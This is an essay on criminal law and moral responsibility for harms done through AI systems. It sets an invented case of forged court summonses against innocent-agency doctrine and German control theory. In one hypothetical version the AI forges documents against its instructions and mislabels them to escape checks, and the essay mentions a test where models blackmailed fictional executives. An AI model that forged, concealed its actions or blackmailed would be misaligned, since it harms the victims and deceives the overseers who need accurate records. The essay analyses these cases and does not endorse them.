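# When an AI system stops being an innocent instrument of its deployers

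## The question and the terms it needs

Criminal law has long dealt with people who commit crimes through somebody else. If a man tricks a courier into delivering a bomb, the common law calls the courier an innocent agent and treats the man as having delivered it himself. AI systems strain this rule because they now do much of the planning that the sender used to do. How closely does an AI system resemble the tricked courier, and what would have to be true of the system for it to bear part of the responsibility? Lawyers start from the courier's case, while moral philosophers ask whether anyone can deserve blame for acting on values that someone else installed.

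### One forged summons, four versions

In an invented case, a debt-collection firm licenses an AI system from the company that trained it. A collections manager gives the system its tasks. The system reads account files and writes and sends letters, and nobody checks each letter before it goes out. Several hundred debtors receive a fake county court summons demanding the debt plus court costs that no court has awarded, and some of them pay.

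Here are four ways this could have come about.

- Version A: the manager orders the forgery. The system writes the summons and sends it.
- Version B: the manager gives the system a template and tells it that the papers are genuine and that the court wants them served. The system fills in the names and sends them.
- Version C: the manager sets a lawful target, say 30 per cent of overdue accounts by the end of the quarter, and says nothing about method. The system hits on forgery.
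- Version D: the developer has trained the system not to forge documents, and the firm's standing instructions forbid it too. The system forges the summons anyway and logs the letters as ordinary reminders.

Who forged the summons? In version A, almost everyone will say that the manager did and that the system was only a tool. They will say the same about version B, perhaps faster, since the manager also lied to the system. In version C, the natural answer is that the system did, though people will feel some discomfort about what that means. In version D, they will be even more inclined to blame the system, because it acted against what everyone had told it and then hid that it had done so.

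The debtors receive the same piece of paper in every version. The versions differ in how much the people knew and wanted, and in how much of the choosing they left to the system. If a human clerk took the system's place, somebody would be guilty in each version. In version A, a clerk who knowingly obeyed would be guilty along with the manager. In version B, the clerk would be a dupe and only the manager would be guilty. In versions C and D, the clerk alone would be the forger, at least if the manager had no idea. With the AI system instead of the clerk, the manager is still guilty in A and B, but in C and D there may be no guilty person.

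Version C is plausible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which a user gives an AI system a legal objective and the system commits a crime in pursuing it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives a similar example in which a company lets an AI system handle its investor communications and the system learns that false statements bring in more agreements. Version D has some experimental support. The same paper describes a developer's test of 16 advanced models in a simulated business, where some models blackmailed fictional executives even when expressly told not to. The test is evidence that such behaviour can happen, but it provides very little evidence about how often it would happen in a real collections office.

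### The forbidden act and the guilty mind

Most serious crimes have two parts. The forbidden act, or *actus reus*, is what the offender must do or bring about. The guilty mind, or *mens rea*, is the mental state the offence requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Two related English offences, both of which fit the forged summons, show how much the mental state matters.

Section 135 of the *County Courts Act 1984* makes it an offence to deliver a false copy of a county court summons, or cause someone to receive one, "knowing it to be false". The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. Section 136 makes it unlawful to deliver a document that looks as if the court issued it when the court did not, and the penalty is a fine. Section 136 doesn't mention knowledge, though English courts sometimes read a mental element into a statute that doesn't state one. The conduct is nearly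 the same under both sections, and most of the difference in penalty comes from what the offender knew.

Forgery in the strict sense requires more than making a false instrument. Under the *Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981*, the maker must also intend that somebody will accept it as genuine and, because of that, act to their own or another's prejudice. According to a textbook chapter from Oxford University Press, all of the Act's forgery offences require proof of this kind of intention.

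The manager has the knowledge and the intention in versions A and B, but has neither in version C. It doesn't help a prosecutor to show that the system had information marking the summons as false, because the legal question, as the Law Commission says, is what the relevant person knew. Prosecuting the firm instead runs into the same problem. A company is generally guilty of such an offence only if the law can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of a human being, and in version C no human being had the required state of mind.

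That leaves recklessness, which roughly means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it. It is enough for some offences, including the one in the Law Commission's investor example, but not for section 135 or for forgery. Even where it is enough, the Law Commission thinks it may be hard to prove. The company may not have foreseen that particular risk, or may have thought it so remote that taking it seemed reasonable.

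This applies only to the first batch of letters. Once a debtor complains, a manager who lets the system carry on does so knowingly, and version C starts to become much more like version A.

### Blame, punishment and compensation

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here, and people arguing about AI often slide between them.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if blame or praise would be appropriate, even if no court is involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most accounts share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, with some control over it; knowledge of the possible consequences and the ability to consider them; and the freedom to choose how to act. The manager in version C has some causal connection to the outcome but probably doesn't meet the knowledge condition, unless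 the manager ought to have foreseen the outcome.

Criminal responsibility is guilt of an offence that the law defines in advance. The state prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction brings punishment.

Civil responsibility mostly concerns who must pay compensation. The injured person sues, the usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, and the defendant may have to pay even without a guilty mind. In American debt-collection law, for example, the U.S. Code's *False or misleading representations* section forbids a debt collector to use a written communication that simulates a court document, or to give the false impression that documents are legal process. Neither rule mentions what the collector knew, although the rule on credit information in the same list does. A collector who breaks the statute owes the debtor any actual damage, up to $1,000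 more if the court allows it, and the costs of the action, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1997) set out.

A firm can be liable without anyone having committed a crime or clearly done wrong. In version C, an American firm might well owe its debtors money, even though no one is guilty of a serious crime and reasonable people disagree about whether anyone did wrong. We therefore can't conclude from the firm's liability that it forged anything.

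### Developer, deployer, user, and the word "agent"

The developer trains the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a particular task. In the summons case, the developer is the company that licensed the system out, the deployer is the collection firm, and the user is the manager. Real supply chains are more complicated. The Law Commission counts seven steps, from collecting data, through further training for a specific task, to monitoring after release, and a different company may handle each one. One company can also fill more than one role.

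The roles matter because different parties have control and knowledge. The manager saw the results coming in but had no say in how the developer trained the system, and the developer, who shaped the system's dispositions, has never heard of these debtors. Krook describes the system as operating within nested instructions, some from the developer and some from the user, which is why version D has two prohibitions.

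There is also a risk that the law will blame the nearest person, regardless of how much control that person actually had. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, illustrates this risk with the fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving test vehicle. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the human safety driver. In the summons case, the manager would be the person at risk.

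Then there is "agent", which has two meanings. In philosophy an agent is one who acts, the party that performs an action and brings something about. In commerce and much of law an agent is one who acts for another, as an estate agent does for a landlord, and the person behind the act is the principal. (Criminal lawyers also use "principal" for the person who commits a crime, as opposed to an accessory who helps or encourages it. "Perpetrator" is clearer for that.)

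An estate agent is an agent in both senses, but whether an AI system is too is an open question. The phrase "AI agent" mostly suggests the commercial sense, and Krook defends the phrase by arguing that the system acts on the user's behalf. This does not show that the system is an agent in the philosopher's sense, still less that it is a *moral* agent, one that can deserve blame. Version D shows how the two senses can diverge. The system was still collecting debts for the firm, so it loosely acted for the firm. But it used a method the firm had ruled out, and saying that the forgery was done "on the firm's behalf" already takes a side.

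### Where the law stands

Krook notes that the law treats an AI system as software or property, and the Law Commission notes that AI systems "can neither be sued or prosecuted".

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) sets out the dominant theory, under which a legal person is anything the law makes a subject of rights or duties. Companies, ships and towns already qualify. Legislators could add AI systems, but some American states have passed laws to prevent this, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists artificial intelligence alongside weather and astronomical objects among the things denied personhood. Tennessee's law, which excludes AI from the word "person" throughout the state's code, became law in April 2026, according to *HB 849* (2025), a page on the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy.

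A proposal in Kentucky has a more practical aim. James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that the law would also confirm that nobody can use AI to avoid criminal liability. The concern is that a manager could blame the machine for a crime.

A Florida investigation shows what prosecutors do with a rule like this. In April 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, announced an inquiry into conversations between the chatbot and the gunman in a shooting at Florida State University. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. Because it isn't one, the office is investigating OpenAI, which, Newsday reported, says it had no responsibility for the shooting. Uthmeier's comparison assumes a person who understood what the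 gunman meant to do, and the hard part of the problem is whether anything in the system corresponds to that understanding.

### Two kinds of autonomy

The word that causes the most trouble is "autonomous". Engineers and philosophers both use it, and they mean different things.

Engineering autonomy is the ability to act and adapt without continuous human control. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, judges and academics, uses "autonomous" in this sense in its legal statement on AI harms. Its draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to a summary by the law firm CMS, the draft explained autonomy in terms of output that nobody programmed in advance, an unpredictable link between input and output, opaque reasoning and limited control by the user. These features all concern what people can foresee, understand or steer, not what the system values or whether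 it values anything.

In philosophy, autonomy means self-government, or acting on one's own values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an autonomous person as someone who acts on authentic thoughts and motivations and can control her behaviour, and notes that computer scientists use the word differently. Either kind of autonomy can exist without the other. A robot vacuum cleaner finds its way round a flat unaided but has no values to act on. A paralysed man who needs help with every movement may govern himself as fully as anyone else.

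Much of the dispute over cases like version C comes from confusing engineering autonomy with self-government. The firm's lawyer says that the system acted autonomously, so the forgery was the system's doing and the firm should go free. That premise is about engineering autonomy, but the system can be blamed only if it governs itself. A critic can just as easily make the opposite mistake, arguing that the system has no values of its own, so the choice to forge must really have been the firm's. But the system's lack of self-government doesn't show what the manager knew or could have predicted.

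Engineering autonomy does affect liability, but not in the way the firm's lawyer hopes. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce's final statement, published in July 2026, says that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes in that mode. The statement covers only private law and, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* page explains, only harms that nobody caused deliberately, so it doesn't apply to the crime of forgery. On that view, added autonomy moves liability from some people to others and puts none of it on the machine. Added autonomy may also leave a responsibility gap, a harm that it seems someone should answer for but nobody can fairly be blamed for.

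The system in version D plainly has a good deal of engineering autonomy, since it found a method that its makers and owners had tried to close off. In a clerk, the concealment would be strong evidence of a guilty mind. But the system might mislabel its letters simply because letters logged as reminders don't get stopped, and so bring in money. That would show that it can adapt to being watched, but not that the values behind the forgery were its own.

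## The innocent agent in the common law

When a manager tricks a clerk into serving forged summonses by telling him they are genuine, the clerk commits the forbidden act but only the manager has the guilty mind. On a strict reading both would go free, because the offence requires the same person to supply both elements. English judges have avoided that result since the sixteenth century by treating the clerk's act as the manager's own.

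### What a prosecutor has to prove

The principal is guilty as a perpetrator if he has the mens rea for the offence and causes somebody else, who is not guilty of it, to do the forbidden act. Australian law has the same rule. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for Australian barristers, takes the rule from the High Court's decision in *Pinkstone v R* (2004) and illustrates it with an adult who induces a young child to do the forbidden act and a smuggler who imports drugs through an airline.

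*R v Michael* (1840) is the standard English example. *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) describes how a mother wanted to kill her baby, who was boarding with a nurse. She gave the nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away. Later the nurse's young son gave the baby a fatal dose. The jury convicted the mother of murder because she had used the nurse and the boy, who were guilty of nothing, although she hadn't chosen the boy or known that he would play any part. So at least in a murder case, the principal doesn't need to control the agent closely, or even to know who the agent will be.

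American legislatures have put the rule into statutes. Many states have drawn on the Model Penal Code, a model statute from the American Law Institute. Under its section 2.06(2)(a), a person answers for someone else's conduct if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" while acting with "the kind of culpability that is sufficient for the commission of the offense". The federal provision, 18 U.S.C. 2(b), doesn't require whoever performs the act to be innocent. Anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is "punishable as a principal" if the act would be a federal offence "if directly performed by him or another".

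Under the Model Penal Code, a principal who acts through an innocent agent needs only the mental state that the offence itself requires, so recklessness is enough if it is enough for the offence. A 1989 New Zealand bill was narrower and covered only a person who *intentionally* caused the act. Alldridge finds no support for that limit in the history of the common law. The difference matters for a principal who doesn't want a crime but knows that the person he is sending out may commit one.

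Timing is also a problem, because criminal law normally requires the guilty mind and the act to coincide, and the principal may be asleep when the agent acts. Alldridge's example is Fagin in *Oliver Twist*, who sends boys out to steal handkerchiefs and could be thinking about anything when one of them reaches into a pocket. On Alldridge's reading, the Model Penal Code solves this by using the principal's state of mind when he sends the agent out.

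A principal who changes his mind may still be guilty of the crime his innocent agent completes. In *White v Ridley* (1978), a man consigned cannabis to Australia by air and afterwards tried to have the shipment stopped. The airline, which didn't know what it was carrying, delivered it anyway. The High Court of Australia held that the sender was still guilty of importing the drug, because his attempt to stop it had not broken the causal link between his sending it and its arrival. An innocent agent can be harder to stop than a guilty one because he sees nothing wrong with continuing.

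### Who counts as innocent

Infancy is the simplest ground. A child under ten cannot commit a crime in England, so on the usual textbook view an adult who sends a nine-year-old to steal is himself the thief. The old authority is *R v Manley* (1844), where a nine-year-old boy took money from his father's till and gave it to the defendant. At the time, a nine-year-old could be guilty of theft if the prosecution proved that he knew he was doing wrong. The judge thought that a boy without that knowledge could be the defendant's innocent agent. Alldridge calls the case weak authority, partly because the offence was unusually specific. Still, the judge did not treat the boy's age as decisive and cared about what this particular boy understood.

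There is surprisingly little authority for treating an insane person as an innocent agent. Textbooks cite *R v Tyler and Price* (1838), in which a man everyone accepted was insane gathered a mob and, at its head, killed a constable. The court convicted two of his followers as perpetrators. But he was leading them, so it is very odd to describe him as their instrument. Alldridge argues, convincingly, that the decision rested on a much wider idea of perpetration. Judges at the time held that everyone who assembled for a felony was a perpetrator of it. An insane agent probably is an innocent one, but this case doesn't establish that.

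In most of the real cases, the innocent agent doesn't know the facts. In *Saunders and Archer* (1575), Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate a little and passed the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child. *R v Butt* (1884) involved much the same crime as version B of the forged summons case, which has a human clerk. An employee gave his firm's bookkeeper false information, meaning it to go into the accounts, and the bookkeeper entered it in good faith. The employee was guilty of falsifying the accounts.

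The agent may also be mistaken about consent. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), Leak led a drunken friend, Cogan, to believe that Leak's wife was willing to have sex with him, when she was not. Cogan escaped conviction because of his mistake, and Leak argued on appeal that he could not have aided a rape that nobody had committed. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting rape. It added that the prosecution could have charged him as the perpetrator, acting through Cogan, and that remark has drawn criticism ever since.

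Duress fits less comfortably within innocent agency, because someone who acts under a threat usually knows what she is doing. In *R v Bourne* (1952), a husband forced his wife into a sexual act with a dog. He argued that she would have had a defence of duress, so there was no offence for him to have aided. The court rejected the argument and upheld his conviction as an accessory. In *R v Howe* (1987), counsel argued in the House of Lords that a person who coerces another acts through an innocent agent, but according to Alldridge none of the judges adopted the idea. In English law, then, the coercer is guilty, most likely as an accessory.

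A justified agent has done nothing wrong. In *Bailey v Commonwealth* (1985), a Virginia case, a man used a citizens' band radio to goad a drunk acquaintance with very poor eyesight into waiting on his porch with a gun. He then rang the police to report an armed man. The police came and, in the confrontation that followed, shot the acquaintance dead. The court upheld the caller's conviction for involuntary manslaughter and was prepared to treat the officers as his innocent agents. Nobody could be an *accessory* to what the officers did, because it was lawful. But as Alldridge points out, one person can still cause another's death through someone else's lawful act, as when a witness's perjury sends someone to execution.

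### A free and informed choice

A child, a dupe and a coerced wife don't make a free choice with knowledge of the facts. When an agent does make such a choice, lawyers treat the act as his own. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the standard formulation in *Causation in the Law*: the "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" of a second person, who means to exploit the situation but isn't acting in concert with the first, normally relieves the first of responsibility.

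In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal quotes this passage alongside an explanation by the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams. Williams wrote that one person may urge another to do something, promise that they will benefit and tell them it is a duty. Doing so may make the act much more likely, but it doesn't cause the act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. This is a rule about responsibility, and it holds however predictable the second person's choice was.

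The House of Lords applied the free-choice rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The Lords said that someone in Kennedy's position is "never" guilty of manslaughter when the drug user is a fully informed and responsible adult. They also said that the law does not assume a free choice by people who are young, vulnerable or not fully responsible for their actions, or in cases of duress, necessity, deception or mistake. These exceptions are nearly the same as the grounds on which an agent counts as innocent. Innocent agency and the free-choice rule seem to express a single idea, that responsibility stops at an agent who could choose properly and otherwise passes back to the person behind the agent.

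The Field case tested how much the agent has to know. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher of 69, and persuaded him to change his will. Farquhar died in October 2015 after taking whisky and the sedative Dalmane. At Field's trial, the judge told the jury that supplying the whisky could count as a cause of death if Farquhar didn't know that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, reasoning that Field's hidden purpose had changed the nature of what Farquhar was doing, because Farquhar thought he was drinking with someone who would look after him.

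In April 2026 a differently constituted Court of Appeal disagreed and quashed the conviction. Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky, and there was no evidence that he drank it counting on Field to rescue him. The judges contrasted this with a weak swimmer who enters the water only because a false friend has promised to help. They also said that it would have been a perfectly straightforward murder if the prosecution had proved that Field secretly gave him the Dalmane, expecting him to then drink and die, because Farquhar wouldn't have known how dangerous the whisky had become. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal. According to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*, the court held that *Kennedy* remains good law and that a supplier's secret wish to kill does not by itself make the other person's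 decision uninformed. Field still faces a retrial.

So ignorance of the act and its dangers counts, but ignorance of what the person behind it hopes to achieve isn't enough. Farquhar was a victim, not an agent committing a crime, but the same distinction seems right for agents. A clerk who knows that a summons is false isn't innocent merely because he doesn't know why his manager wants it sent.

A person who acts through a free agent usually remains liable. If the agent commits a crime, the person behind him is an accessory, and under the *Accessories and Abettors Act 1861* an accessory is liable to the same punishment as the perpetrator. A manager who tells a willing clerk to forge a summons is therefore as guilty as one who tricks an honest clerk into doing so. (Under German law, the manager may sometimes be a perpetrator even though the clerk is guilty too.) Kennedy was not guilty of manslaughter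 because the drug user committed no crime by injecting himself, so there was no crime to which Kennedy could be an accessory. The liability of a person behind a free agent depends greatly on whether that agent can commit crimes.

### The agent who is partly guilty

Agents often know only part of what they are doing. Suppose a courier knows his parcel is illegal but thinks it contains untaxed cigarettes, when it actually contains a bomb. He is innocent of murder, though not of all wrongdoing, and it would be absurd if his willingness to smuggle tobacco protected the bomber. It is therefore sensible to assess innocence separately for each offence.

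The Law Commission took that course in its draft Criminal Code of 1989. In one of its examples, which Alldridge quotes, D encourages E to trip up P. D knows P has a bone condition and wants P to break a leg, while E expects only a bruise or a cut. P's leg breaks. E is guilty of recklessly causing harm, and D is guilty as a perpetrator of intentionally causing serious harm. D has used E's ignorance of the bone condition just as Michael used the nurse's ignorance of the poison.

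The courts have found this harder. In *R v Richards* (1973), a wife arranged for two men to beat up her husband. They hurt him less than she had wanted and were convicted of malicious wounding, while she was convicted of the more serious offence of wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to malicious wounding, holding that an accessory who wasn't present could not be guilty of a more serious offence than the perpetrators. It left her sentence unchanged, which Alldridge calls "typical, unprincipled English pragmatism".

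The American criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish defended *Richards* in *Complicity, Cause, and Blame* (1985). The two men had acted freely and knew they were beating someone up. Kadish thought that nobody causes another person's free act, so Mrs Richards could share only in the crime the men committed. But this view lets a mastermind benefit from hiring people less vicious than herself.

In *Howe* the House of Lords rejected *Richards*. Lord Mackay said that if the instigator intended the killing, his liability is not reduced to manslaughter when the killer is guilty only of manslaughter "for some reason special to himself". Alldridge accepts this for one sort of case, such as when Fagin turns Bill Sikes against Nancy and Sikes kills her in a rage. Even if Sikes has a partial defence of provocation, he killed her with the intent that murder requires, and the defence is personal to him, so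 Fagin can be an accessory to murder.

But the Lords were considering a different case, in which Clarkson threatens Burke to make him kill a man, and Burke goes out with a gun that goes off by accident and kills the man. Burke has done nothing that resembles murder, so Clarkson can't be an accessory to one. Alldridge solves this by treating Clarkson himself as the murderer, because he sent Burke out with intent to kill and a death followed, though not in the way he planned. That seems right, and very close to what the jury decided in *Michael*, where the poison reached the baby through someone other than the person the defendant had chosen to give it.

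### Crimes that seem impossible by proxy

Murder is an easy crime to commit through somebody else, because the law defines it by a result. It doesn't much matter whether the killer uses a nurse, a postman or a poisonous snake. Alldridge contrasts such result-crimes with conduct-crimes, which consist in doing a particular thing. These can be harder to commit through another, because the person behind the act may not have done that thing himself. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver followed his conductor's careless directions. Neither was guilty of careless driving, because the driver had not been careless and the conductor had not driven. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), the court held that a man who sent his dog onto someone's land had not himself entered it.

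Other offences can be committed only by people with a particular status, such as the holder of an alcohol licence. Both obstacles arose in *Cogan and Leak*. It was Cogan who had intercourse with Leak's wife, mistakenly believing that she consented, and under the law in 1976 a husband living with his wife could not be guilty of raping her. The House of Lords abolished that immunity in 1991, but it is still a strain to say that one man has intercourse by means of another man's body.

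Kadish, who called such crimes "nonproxyable", thought these limits "wholly technical". Someone who helps a *guilty* agent to commit one of these crimes is liable as an accessory even if he could never have committed it himself, and Kadish saw no reason why he should escape liability by using an innocent agent instead. Alldridge replies that the technicality protects people. Under the principle of legality, courts may punish only conduct that the law has clearly forbidden in advance, so they may not punish a defendant merely for doing something equally bad.

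Legislators have mostly followed Kadish on status. Under section 2.06(5) of the Model Penal Code, a person who is legally incapable of committing an offence himself can usually still be guilty of it through someone else. Congress made a similar change in 1951 by adding the words "or another" to 18 U.S.C. 2(b). An outsider who tricks a bank officer into making a false entry can therefore be guilty of an offence that only bank officers can commit directly. However, the Model Penal Code refers to an innocent or irresponsible *person* as the agent, which on its face excludes a trained monkey or a machine.

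### Whether the doctrine is needed

Alldridge would do without innocent agency altogether. He thinks judges came to rely on it because, under an old rule, nobody could be an accessory unless there was a perpetrator whom a court could convict. Until 1826 the court even had to convict the perpetrator first. A judge faced with Michael or Fagin therefore had to choose between calling the defendant a perpetrator and letting the defendant go. If the law instead tied an accessory's guilt to a *wrongful act*, whether or not the person who did it could be convicted, most of the need for the doctrine would disappear. Michael would still be a murderer, on ordinary principles of causation. Leak would be an accessory to rape, and Fagin would be guilty of procuring thefts and handling stolen goods.

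Kadish objected to this kind of solution. He argued that because Cogan committed no crime, Cogan did nothing that the criminal law prohibited, so there was no prohibited act for Leak to be an accessory to. Alldridge's position is stronger. An acquittal doesn't mean that the defendant's act was permitted. Leak's wife would have been entitled to fight Cogan off regardless of what he believed, which is hard to explain if his act was lawful.

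Alldridge also shows that a general rule of innocent agency can produce the wrong result. The 1989 draft code would have made a person a perpetrator whenever the one she encouraged had a defence. Suppose a girl of fifteen encourages a man to have sex with her, and he has a defence because he believes she is sixteen. The law refuses to treat her as an accessory because the offence exists to protect her. Under the draft, the man's mistake would have removed that protection and made her the perpetrator.

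In *Participating in Crime* (2007) the Law Commission kept the doctrine but narrowed it. Its draft bill covers a person who intentionally causes someone else to do a criminal act, where the other person is not guilty because he is under ten, has a defence of insanity or lacks the fault that the offence requires. The bill treats the agent's act as the principal's own, even if only people of a certain description can commit the offence. Duress isn't on the list, so a coercer would be liable as an accessory. The man who believes that the girl is sixteen might still count as lacking fault, so the narrower list doesn't clearly exclude that example. Parliament has not enacted the bill.

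Alldridge concedes that such a statute answers the complaint about legality, because if Parliament says that causing the act is enough, the indictment no longer relies on the fiction that the defendant performed it. The remaining disagreement is about labels. The Commission had argued in 1989 that ordinary people would be puzzled to hear a man called an accessory to murder when he had killed someone by getting an innocent postman to deliver a letter bomb. Alldridge answers that the bomber is a murderer on any view, so no special doctrine is needed to call him one.

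He would rather Parliament define particular offences so that they can be committed through others. The two offences in the summons case show the difference this makes. Section 135 of the *County Courts Act 1984* extends to causing someone to receive the summons, so its wording covers a manager who deceives his clerk. Forgery, however, requires *making* the false document, so if the clerk typed the summons in good faith, convicting the manager of forging it still depends on treating the clerk as the manager's innocent agent.

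## Acting through a person who is also guilty

In English law, a manager who gets a willing clerk to forge a summons is an accessory. German courts sometimes treat someone in the manager's position as a perpetrator, even though the clerk is guilty as well. They decide this by how much control that person had over what happened.

Section 25(1) of the German Criminal Code punishes as a perpetrator anyone who commits an offence "themselves or through another". It doesn't specify whether the other person has to be innocent. The drafters disagreed about this and deliberately left the question open, as the Federal Court of Justice (BGH 1994) recounted in its ruling on killings at the East German border.

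If the person behind the act isn't a perpetrator, he will usually be an instigator. Under section 26, an instigator is someone who intentionally induces another person to commit an intentional unlawful act. Instigators face the same range of penalties as perpetrators, while someone who only helps gets a reduced penalty.

### Three kinds of control

The German scholar Claus Roxin argued in 1963 that the perpetrator of a crime is whoever controls the course of events. German lawyers call this *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act. Someone who fires a gun normally has it. Roxin thought someone in the background could have it too, in three main ways.

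One way to commit a crime through another person is to coerce him. German law generally excuses a person who breaks the law to escape an immediate danger to life, limb or liberty that he can't otherwise avoid. If a gunman creates such a danger to make a driver run somebody over, the gunman controls the driver through fear and is the perpetrator.

Another is causing or exploiting an error. Koch (2008) discusses the Sirius case of 1983, in which a man persuaded a gullible woman that he came from the planet Sirius. He told her that she could reach a higher form of existence by leaving her body, and that a new one was waiting for her in a hotel on Lake Geneva. He said she would need money there, so she should take out life insurance and name him as the beneficiary. On his advice she dropped a running hairdryer into her bath, and survived only because of a technical fault. He was guilty of attempting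 to murder her through her own act. Unlike Peter Farquhar, who knew he was drinking whisky, she did not know that her act would simply kill her.

The last is control through an organisation. Roxin was thinking of Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann, who sent people to their deaths from behind a desk. Many of the men who carried out such orders were neither deceived nor under threat, so they were fully guilty. But the official could still count on the killings happening, because if one man refused, another would take his place. Roxin set three conditions: the organisation must have a tight hierarchy, its members must be replaceable, and it must operate at least partly outside the law. The last condition is needed because the head of a law-abiding organisation can't rely on people to follow a criminal order.

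People used through coercion or error are mostly people whom a common lawyer would also want to excuse. Organisational control is different, because it makes the person in control a perpetrator even though the person who carries out the crime is also guilty.

### The Cat King

A person who acts on a mistaken belief can be guilty too. The leading example in *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (Kretschmer, 2020) is the Cat King case. A woman, H, and a man, P, lived with R, who was easily led and in love with H. They used acting tricks, pretended hypnosis and mystical rituals to convince R that a being called the Cat King had embodied evil for thousands of years and now threatened the world.

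In 1986 H learned that a former boyfriend had married. Out of jealousy she decided to have R kill the man's wife, and P, who wanted to be rid of a rival, went along with it. They told R that the Cat King demanded the woman as a sacrifice and would otherwise destroy millions of people. R realised that this would be murder and appealed to the commandment against killing, but they answered that it didn't apply to a divine mission. He went to the woman's flower shop, pretended to want roses and stabbed her with a knife P had given him. Other people came to her aid and she survived.

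The trial court gave R nine years in prison and ordered his confinement in a psychiatric hospital. It gave H and P life sentences for attempted murder. On appeal in 1988, the Federal Court of Justice held that R had made a mistake about the law. He thought he was allowed to kill one innocent person to save millions, which German law doesn't permit. Such a mistake removes guilt only if the person couldn't have avoided it, and R could have.

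So R was guilty, and the court held that H and P were perpetrators as well, because they had deliberately created his error and used it to start and steer the attack. The court refused to set a rigid rule for such cases. It said that whether the person behind the act is a perpetrator depends on the kind and extent of the error and on how intensely that person influenced the one who acted.

Kretschmer asks what would have happened if the Cat King had demanded the destruction of a picture instead. Under the court's reasoning, R would have escaped punishment, because the law allows people to damage property to save lives and R sincerely believed lives were at stake. Kretschmer finds this absurd and thinks a secular legal system should ignore superstitious mistakes altogether.

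But the example also supports the court's decision about H and P. They would have had the same control over R whether they sent him to destroy a picture or to kill a woman. If they had sent him to destroy the picture, R would have been innocent and they would have been perpetrators on almost any view. R was guilty in the actual case because the law is stricter about killing, and it is hard to see how that could have reduced H and P's control over him.

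### The border killings

The 1994 ruling concerned seven people who died trying to leave East Germany between 1971 and 1989. The defendants, Heinz Keßler, Fritz Streletz and Hans Albrecht, had sat on the National Defence Council. The defence minister's annual orders to the border troops depended on the Council's decisions, and the policy was to stop escapes by any means, even if the refugee died. Commanders told the guards that they would face consequences if someone escaped. Guards who prevented an escape received commendations, even when they had killed someone to do it.

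The defendants knew the effects of their decisions. At a meeting in 1971, Keßler and Streletz considered a report that a new fragmentation mine had fatally injured 75 per cent of the animals it hit in trials. Keßler asked whether the mine could be filled with hard rubber balls instead. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, decided to keep the lethal version.

The trial court convicted Keßler and Streletz as instigators and Albrecht as a helper. It thought the leaders lacked control because a guard made the final decision whether to shoot and officers could have switched off the mines. The BGH disagreed and convicted all three as perpetrators of intentional killing.

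The BGH accepted that a person behind a fully responsible actor normally isn't a perpetrator, but it made an exception for cases where his contribution leads almost automatically to the crime he wants. This can happen when he uses an organisation in which his contribution sets off a regular sequence of events. He must know that the organisation works this way, exploit its members' readiness to commit the crime, and want the result as the outcome of his own action. The court repeated the rule in a later case about members of East Germany's Politburo.

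The court's strongest argument compares the leaders with people who act through innocent agents. The court pointed out that someone who acts through a deceived or insane person often has much less control over the result than these leaders had. This is clearly true of the mother in *R v Michael*, whose poison reached her baby through a child she hadn't chosen. If she was a perpetrator, it seems perverse to say that the Council members weren't, merely because the guards were guilty too.

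The court also didn't need to settle whether each guard was guilty. It noted that its approach makes it unnecessary to decide whether the person who acted did so in good faith, which can be very hard to establish.

Under this doctrine, someone who commits a crime through another person does not become a mere accessory just because that other person is also guilty. If a court one day found that the AI system in version A, where the manager orders the forgery, had made a guilty choice of its own, it would still have to ask how much control the manager had before treating him as an accessory.

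Version C, in which the manager sets a collection target and the system itself comes up with forging summonses, is harder. The East German leaders had also set a target, that nobody should get across the border. They didn't need refugees to die, but they knew that some would and accepted it, which German law treats as intending the deaths. The Council members received reports of the dead and continued the policy, so the manager resembles them only once complaints about the summonses reach him.

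### Whether instigation would do

Some German scholars reject the idea of a perpetrator behind a perpetrator. Under what they call the responsibility principle, someone who is fully responsible for a crime can't also be another person's tool. Kretschmer tends to agree. A test based on the actor's guilt is more predictable than one based on influence and control, which leaves judges to weigh each case as they like. It also isn't clear how much would still count as instigation if everyone with enough influence became a perpetrator.

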